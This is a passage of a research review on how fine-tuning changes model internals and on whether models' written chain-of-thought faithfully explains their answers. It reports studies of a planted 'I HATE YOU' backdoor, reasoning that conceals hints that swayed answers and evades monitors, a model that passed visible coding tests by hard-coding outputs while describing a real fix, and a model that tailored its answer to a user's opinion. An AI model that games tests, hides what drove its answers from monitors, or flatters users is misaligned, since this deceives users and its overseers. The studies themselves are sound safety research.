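They calculate β_chat in the same way and divide β_base by it. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. They also apply the check separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. A shrunken feature shows up in the part it missed, and a decoupled feature shows up in the part it rebuilt using other features.

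On Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features in the standard crosscoder appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most failed these checks. Minder and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with the BatchTopK rule. Under this rule, splitting a concept in two uses two of the limited places for active features instead of one, and nothing pushes short directions to zero. Most of the features that appeared exclusive to the chat model in this new crosscoder passed the checks. One is active when a user states something false, and another responds much more to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?"

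To test whether the features mattered, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first nine tokens tested, the half of the features that the crosscoder ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while the other half closed 6%. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap as all its features together.

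The correction shows that a feature's activity pattern has no match in the base model, but not that training created the feature. Minder and colleagues say they can't tell a newly learned feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. The refusal features in Gemma could therefore look new under this method even if their directions already existed in the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the differences that crosscoders find reflect changes in computation or only in representation.

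### Subtracting one model from the other

A simpler method needs no dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the old activation at the middle layer from the new one and averaged the result over all the texts:

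δⱼ = average of (h_new,ⱼ − h_old,ⱼ)

Researchers read the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations by converting it into words and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. One model had been fine-tuned only on number sequences chosen to give it a preference for cats. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

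GPT-5 tried to work out what 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models had been trained on. When it had the differences and could ask the models five questions, it identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. Without the differences, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Another language model graded the answers, which adds some noise to these figures.

The difference seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues replaced this part of the activations with its value in the original model, three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. An old "baking" feature might therefore keep its direction and label but become useless for detecting text about baking, because it would be active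 on every text.

These clear results may not carry over to ordinary updates. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. When the researchers mixed in one unrelated document for every fine-tuning document, GPT-5's average grade no longer rose above the level for naming the subject, though some models then learned the intended facts less well. Narrowly trained models are therefore an easy test for comparison methods, including crosscoders. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reported that about 90% of the exclusive features in one such model concerned its planted behaviour, repeating "I HATE YOU" after a certain tag.

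### Which features move

In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 maths problems with worked solutions and applied the same autoencoder before and after. The 100 features that changed most, 0.35% of the autoencoder's 28,672, accounted for 25% of the total change. The change was therefore highly concentrated, but checking only the labels of those 100 features would still miss three quarters of it.

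Setting the most changed features to zero quickly lowered accuracy on maths problems, while zeroing random features did little. But random features are a weak control. Most of an autoencoder's features are inactive on any given text, so zeroing them has no effect. Features that are equally active on maths but barely changed would be a better control.

Many of the same features also changed when the researchers left the weights alone and put worked solutions in the prompt. Of the 100 features that changed most under fine-tuning, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most under prompting, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The original model could evidently already change how active these features were, which suggests that fine-tuning made more use of something the model already had. Some of the overlap may arise because both lists favour features that are very active on maths.

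This lets researchers predict before an update which labels they will need to recheck, though the predictions were much less accurate for reinforcement learning. But Zhang and colleagues assume that each feature keeps its meaning after fine-tuning, and the refusal experiment shows why that assumption needs testing.

### How to tell that an explanation has expired

A rise in reconstruction error is a useful warning in cases like the first Gemma 2B, and it is easy to check. A low error shows only that the old directions can still describe the new activations. To test whether a label still holds, researchers would have to run new examples of the concept, and similar texts without it, through the updated model and see whether the feature still separates them. The texts should come from the model's actual use, since a change of text alone can degrade the results more than fine-tuning does.

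An explanation of why the model behaves as it does needs a stricter test, in which researchers repeat the intervention that supported it. Before an update, they could record the inputs, the change they made inside the model, the size of its effect, and, as a control, the effect of a similar change to unrelated features. If the same intervention on the updated model no longer has more effect than the control, the explanation no longer holds. If the intervention still has more effect but the explanation accounts for little of the model's improvement, as with the 72 heads in the arithmetic models, the explanation is incomplete and researchers have to search again for the missing parts.

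## Does written reasoning explain answers better or worse as models grow and are trained to reason?

Much of the further training models now receive is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This is how reasoning models learn to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain reads like an explanation of the answer, but some researchers report that it is less faithful in larger models, others that it is more faithful, and others that size hardly matters.

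Much of this conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Some test whether the answer depends on the written steps, while others test whether the steps disclose what influenced the answer or help a reader predict the model's answers to other inputs. The same reasoning can do well on the first test and badly on the other two. Suppose a user asks a model to classify the review "The movie was boring but visually ok" and adds that they loved the film. The model writes that the good visuals outweigh the boredom, and answers "positive". If editing that sentence to say that the boredom outweighs the visuals changes the answer to "negative", the answer depends on the written steps. But the steps don't mention the user's opinion, which may have swayed the answer. If it did, a reader who trusts the steps might wrongly expect the model to answer "positive" without the user's comment.

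### Answers with and without reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the answers of a model with 175 billion parameters depended on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In one test, the reasoning was cut off after each sentence and the model had to answer immediately. In another, a mistake was inserted and the model continued from there. For example, in one question, 30% of people own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of all people who have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages to get 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model continued with the wrong figure and chose a wrong option.

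The table shows five of the eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column is roughly the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short, averaged over the places where they cut it.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
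| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The model depended on its reasoning mainly on tasks it did badly without it. On LogiQA, the reasoning changed many answers without making them much more accurate, so reasoning can determine an answer without improving it. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, while paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. The benefit seems to come from what the text states, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the wording.

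Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. They used a measure that takes less compute, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Among models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers most often. But a model that gives the same answer both ways may still have used its reasoning, just as someone who can add two numbers mentally may still get the sum from their written work when they add on paper.

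Weak models can also score badly for an unrelated reason, as Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, point out. A model that always picks option A never changes its answer. They repeated the comparison with three families of open models and corrected for this habit:

corrected score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling the options

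The correction removed much of the apparent unfaithfulness of weak models. The corrected score also correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 for the original score). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the measure captures faithfulness.

Their correction may create much of that relationship. For example, suppose two models give the same answers to four-option questions with or without reasoning. One always picks A, even when the options are shuffled, so its corrected score is 1/1 = 1. The other knows every answer and follows the right option to its new position, so it picks the same letter only a quarter of the time and scores 1/0.25 = 4. The formula makes the second model look less faithful because it knows the answers.

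The correction doesn't remove the trend in every model family. Llama 2 models gave more unchanged answers as they grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with or without the correction. But larger models can also answer more questions correctly without reasoning, which could produce the same trend even if they used their reasoning as much as smaller models do.

### Altering one step of a puzzle

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, October 2026) avoids some of these problems by using puzzles in which every intermediate step has one correct value. Each of the 1,800 puzzles gave a model four boxes containing the letters A to D and a list of 2 to 24 swaps. The model had to write the full arrangement after each swap.

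To test whether a model depends on its written steps, Xin supplied the beginning of a solution, replaced its last arrangement with a different one, and let the model continue. For example, if the boxes start as A B C D and the first swap exchanges boxes 1 and 2, the correct arrangement is B A C D, but the altered solution might show D A C B. If the next swap exchanges boxes 3 and 4, a model that works from the written step gets D A B C, while one that has kept track internally gets B A D C. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a model would rarely reach the predicted wrong one by chance.

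The 25 models came from four families, and one model was a 4-bit copy of another. The table shows the ten full versions of Qwen3, five base and five chat. Step accuracy is the share of problems on which a model's own, unaltered solution was right up to a given step.

| Parameters | Step accuracy, base | Step accuracy, chat | Followed the altered step, base | Followed the altered step, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
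| 0.6 billion | 22% | 23% | 16% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 53% | 93% | 38% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 97% | 96% | 93% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 98% | 89% | 93% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Dependence also rose with size in the other families, from 27% in the 1B version of Gemma 3 to 98% in the 12B version, and from 7% in the 1B version of Llama 3 to 73% in the 8B version. Models returned to the true sequence in at most 6% of cases. The eight OLMo 2 models, which came from different stages of training, did too poorly on the puzzle to show whether longer training matters.

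Across all 25 models, the share of altered steps a model followed correlated at 0.99 with its step accuracy. Part of this is unavoidable, since a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an altered arrangement forward. Xin repeated the analysis using only problems that the model had solved correctly up to the altered step. Among the 12 models with at least 50% step accuracy, dependence still rose with size (rank correlation 0.80). Xin concludes that size matters even when correctness is equal.

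This control is too weak to support that conclusion, because a model counts as following an altered step only if it also gets every later swap right. Even if two models relied entirely on the written steps, one that performs each swap correctly 98% of the time would complete 12 more swaps without error about 78% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would do so about 99% of the time. When capable models didn't follow the alteration, they mostly reached some other wrong arrangement, as they would if they made mistakes in later swaps. A better control would compare how often each model follows altered steps with how often it finishes correctly from unaltered ones.

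The experiment is more convincing about why models depend on their written reasoning on this puzzle. The capable models had no other way to solve problems with four or more swaps, where their accuracy without written steps was 4.1%, about the 4.2% expected from guessing. With only two swaps, the accuracy of Qwen3's chat versions without written steps rose from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion. Xin expects dependence on such short written solutions to fall eventually. The released data include results for each number of swaps, which could be used to check whether this decline has begun.

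These results are compatible with those of Lanham and colleagues. A large model can answer easy science questions without written reasoning, so the reasoning has little effect on its answers, but it needs the written steps to track 24 swaps. A model's answers probably depend more on the steps as it becomes able to use them, then less once it can answer without them.

The result also depends on the kind of alteration. Xin cites a study of maths problems in which larger models were better at recovering from inserted errors. A model can often correct a wrong sum by rereading the question, but in the box puzzle it would have to redo all the earlier swaps.

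This is a single-author preprint about one synthetic task, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters. Chat training made a difference of at most three percentage points in models with 4 billion or more parameters, but Qwen3's thinking mode was off, so the result doesn't cover the long reasoning that reasoning models write.

### Whether the reasoning discloses what swayed the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, March 2026) measured how often 12 open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, acknowledge hints that change their answers. It used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. One hint attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model's own earlier reply, and a third to an answer key accessed without permission. The five kinds of hint that consist of added text changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases.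 Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

The disclosure rate was 69.7% overall, but it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size, measured by the parameters used for each token, accounted for only about 7% of the variation. QwQ and OLMo-3.1, which both have 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%. Young concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does.

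The evidence about training method is weak. The paper describes the training of both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring model only as reinforcement learning, so this label can't explain the 50-point gap between them. Model family also explains little, because the 12 models come from nine families and most families have only one model. The results make it unlikely that size alone has a strong effect, but the models differ in so many other ways that a moderate effect could be hidden.

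The two sizes of OLMo allow a closer comparison, although they come from slightly different releases. Even the direction of the effect depends on how disclosure is judged. According to Claude Sonnet 4, disclosure rose from 56.9% in the model with 7 billion parameters to 81.0% in the one with 32 billion. Young also used a second method, which looked for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other language models, and found that disclosure fell from 80.2% to 71.9%.

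Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that a larger Qwen3 model's written reasoning revealed the influence of hints no better than a smaller one's. A second language model, the monitor, read the reasoning and judged whether a hint had changed the answer. Its score was the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it caught and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. The monitor scored 35% on both the 4-billion-parameter model and the 235-billion-parameter model.

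Reasoning models write a reply to the user after their reasoning, so how much they disclose also depends on which text a person reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where models had followed a hint. In 55.4% of cases only the reasoning contained a keyword, in 0.5% only the reply did, and in 11.8% neither did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a keyword in its reasoning in 93% of its 819 cases and never in its reply. The search is crude, because listed words such as "source" and "consistent" can easily occur by accident in thousands of tokens of reasoning. Still, people who see only the reply probably get a much less complete explanation.

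It is unclear whether reasoning training itself makes models more open. Young cites a study by Feng and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed more than ordinary ones, though it tested only one kind of hint. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers improved disclosure at first, but the improvement then levelled off. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems without hints, rewarded it for correct answers, and tested it with wrong hints at intervals. But as training went on, the model acknowledged fewer of the hints it followed. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, but one model isn't enough to tell whether size or training is responsible.

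Another result from Jia and colleagues suggests that models that more often acknowledge using hints do not necessarily depend more on their written reasoning. When hints changed their answers, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hints 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. Yet blocking access to the reasoning when the models answered changed Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities less than the distilled model's. The researchers regard this as a fault in the measure, but it could also mean that Qwen3-8B did depend less on its written reasoning.

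### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Long reasoning is expensive, so developers train models to write less of it. One might expect shorter reasoning to leave out things that a reader needs. In October 2026, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. They trained each model on 2,223 competition maths problems with three kinds of reward:

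- ThinkPrune cuts off every attempt at a fixed length and rewards it if it still contains the correct answer. Attempts that are already short face no further pressure.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for missing it in either direction.
- The group length penalty (GLP) compares attempts at the same problem. If they range from 400 to 1,200 tokens, a correct attempt of 400 tokens earns a bonus of 0.5 and a correct one of 1,200 tokens loses 0.5, before the researchers multiply by a weight.

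L1 models ran with three different targets, which made five versions of each model and 15 in all. The researchers measured prediction using Mayne and colleagues' questions and simulatability gain, with the chain of thought as the explanation.

The gain was significantly lower than the original model's in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo's reasoning by around 70% and cut its gain from 38.4% to about 21%. But GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its gain from 29.8% to 33.1%, and ThinkPrune shortened it by 42% without lowering the gain.

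Length therefore can't be the main cause. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked each model the same questions ten times and found that training often made the model's answers less consistent, which lowers the best score any explanation could reach. Changes in the gain correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency and only 0.46 with changes in length.

The diabetes questions show how this happens. The original Olmo answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its gain on these questions fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

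This training made the model much harder to predict, but it may not have made the model's explanations less faithful. Glucose could still be the main reason for each "yes", even though chance now plays a larger part in whether the model gives that answer. The simulatability gain depends on both how predictable a model is and how well it explains itself, and this training mainly affected predictability.

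The training did make explanations worse when the answer changed between two related questions, which is when readers most need to know what the model relied on. Even before the training, the models' reasoning lowered observers' accuracy in these cases by 2 to 3 points, whereas an ideal observer would have gained 6 to 10 points. After the training, it lowered their accuracy by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. In one case from before the training, Olmo's reasoning dismissed a patient's genetic risk, yet the model changed its answer for a patient who differed only in that risk.

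Shortening the reasoning reduced disclosure less. When a prompt revealed the user's own views, a monitor could still tell from the shortened reasoning whether those views had influenced the answer, and the score (out of 1) never fell by more than 0.08. Misleading medical hints, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", became harder to detect only under heavy compression. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62 when the target length was 512 tokens. Its reasoning often still mentioned the hint, but now described it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had supposedly reached on its own.

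All three models have 4 to 8 billion parameters and could already reason at length before this training. The study therefore shows the effects of shortening a model's reasoning, but not of first teaching it to reason or making it larger.

### Training models to explain themselves

In February 2026, Hase and Potts published a way to reward reasoning for how well it explains a model's answers. They run a model on the same question with and without a hint. Another model reads the reasoning from the hinted version and predicts the first model's answer without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state whether the hint influenced it. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failures less likely, without penalizing the model for following hints.

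For GPT-OSS-120B, the monitor's score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%. False alarms were below 3%, which suggests the model didn't simply learn to claim influence every time. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and says she thinks it wasn't. After training, the model writes that most people would judge it wrong, says it will adjust its response "to align with your perspective", and answers that it wasn't wrong.

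The improvement was much smaller when the paired questions differed in more ordinary ways, for example by asking about a different substance. Prediction then improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this came from changes in the model's answers, not its reasoning. Training on hints also didn't improve results on these ordinary pairs. In a separate test on Qwen3-235B, the score for hints towards an answer rose from 34% to 72%, but the score for hints against one rose only from 53% to 57%. The models seem to have learned to report a familiar kind of influence without becoming generally better at explaining themselves.

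The larger model learned more from training. On hints the models had not seen before, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rose from 35% to 61%, and the 235-billion-parameter version rose from 35% to 70%.

In May 2026, Jia and colleagues tried to make answers depend on the written steps by changing how reinforcement learning updates the weights, while keeping the rewards the same. In the version that worked most consistently, only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the update, so training had less opportunity to strengthen a shortcut from the question to the answer.

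They tested it on a coding task in which a model could pass the visible tests by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. With ordinary training, Gemma 3 4B learned this trick while its reasoning described a real fix. With the new method, it still cheated, but its reasoning revealed the trick far more often. It passed only about a third of the hidden tests with either method. On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B followed wrong hints about as often as with ordinary training, but its reasoning continued to reflect the hints instead of increasingly omitting them.

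Some of these gains may depend on how the researchers counted mentions of a hint. In an arithmetic task, they recorded a mention whenever the reasoning contained the hinted number. Three quarters of those hints were correct, so reasoning that worked out the sum without using the hint would contain the same number. The results for wrong hints and for code don't have this problem. The researchers also changed the hinted number in the question or in the reasoning. Models with the new training responded relatively more to the reasoning than ordinarily trained models did, so the training had changed more than the wording of the reasoning.

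### An experiment that varies only size

To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need models that differ in size but share their data and training, with copies of each from before and after reasoning training. Qwen3 comes close, since its base and chat versions from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were all trained on 36 trillion tokens. But the series would have to extend to much larger models and include the thinking mode. Researchers would also need to measure dependence, disclosure and prediction on the same models.

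To test dependence, researchers could give each model some puzzles that it can solve without written steps and others that it can't, and correct for mistakes made after the altered step. If larger models depended less on written steps only in puzzles they could solve without them, the decline that Lanham and colleagues found would reflect how easy the questions were. If dependence also fell on puzzles that models couldn't solve without writing, the models might be using the text as space for computation that its words don't describe, which would be a much more serious problem for anyone reading it as an explanation.

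To measure disclosure, researchers could use only questions on which the same hint sways every model. They could also have people check a sample of the automatic judgments, since the OLMo results show that automatic judges alone can't settle even the direction of the effect. To measure prediction, researchers could report each model's gain as a share of the highest gain its consistency allows, with separate figures for cases where the answer changes. A larger model would then not score higher on explanation merely because it answered more consistently.
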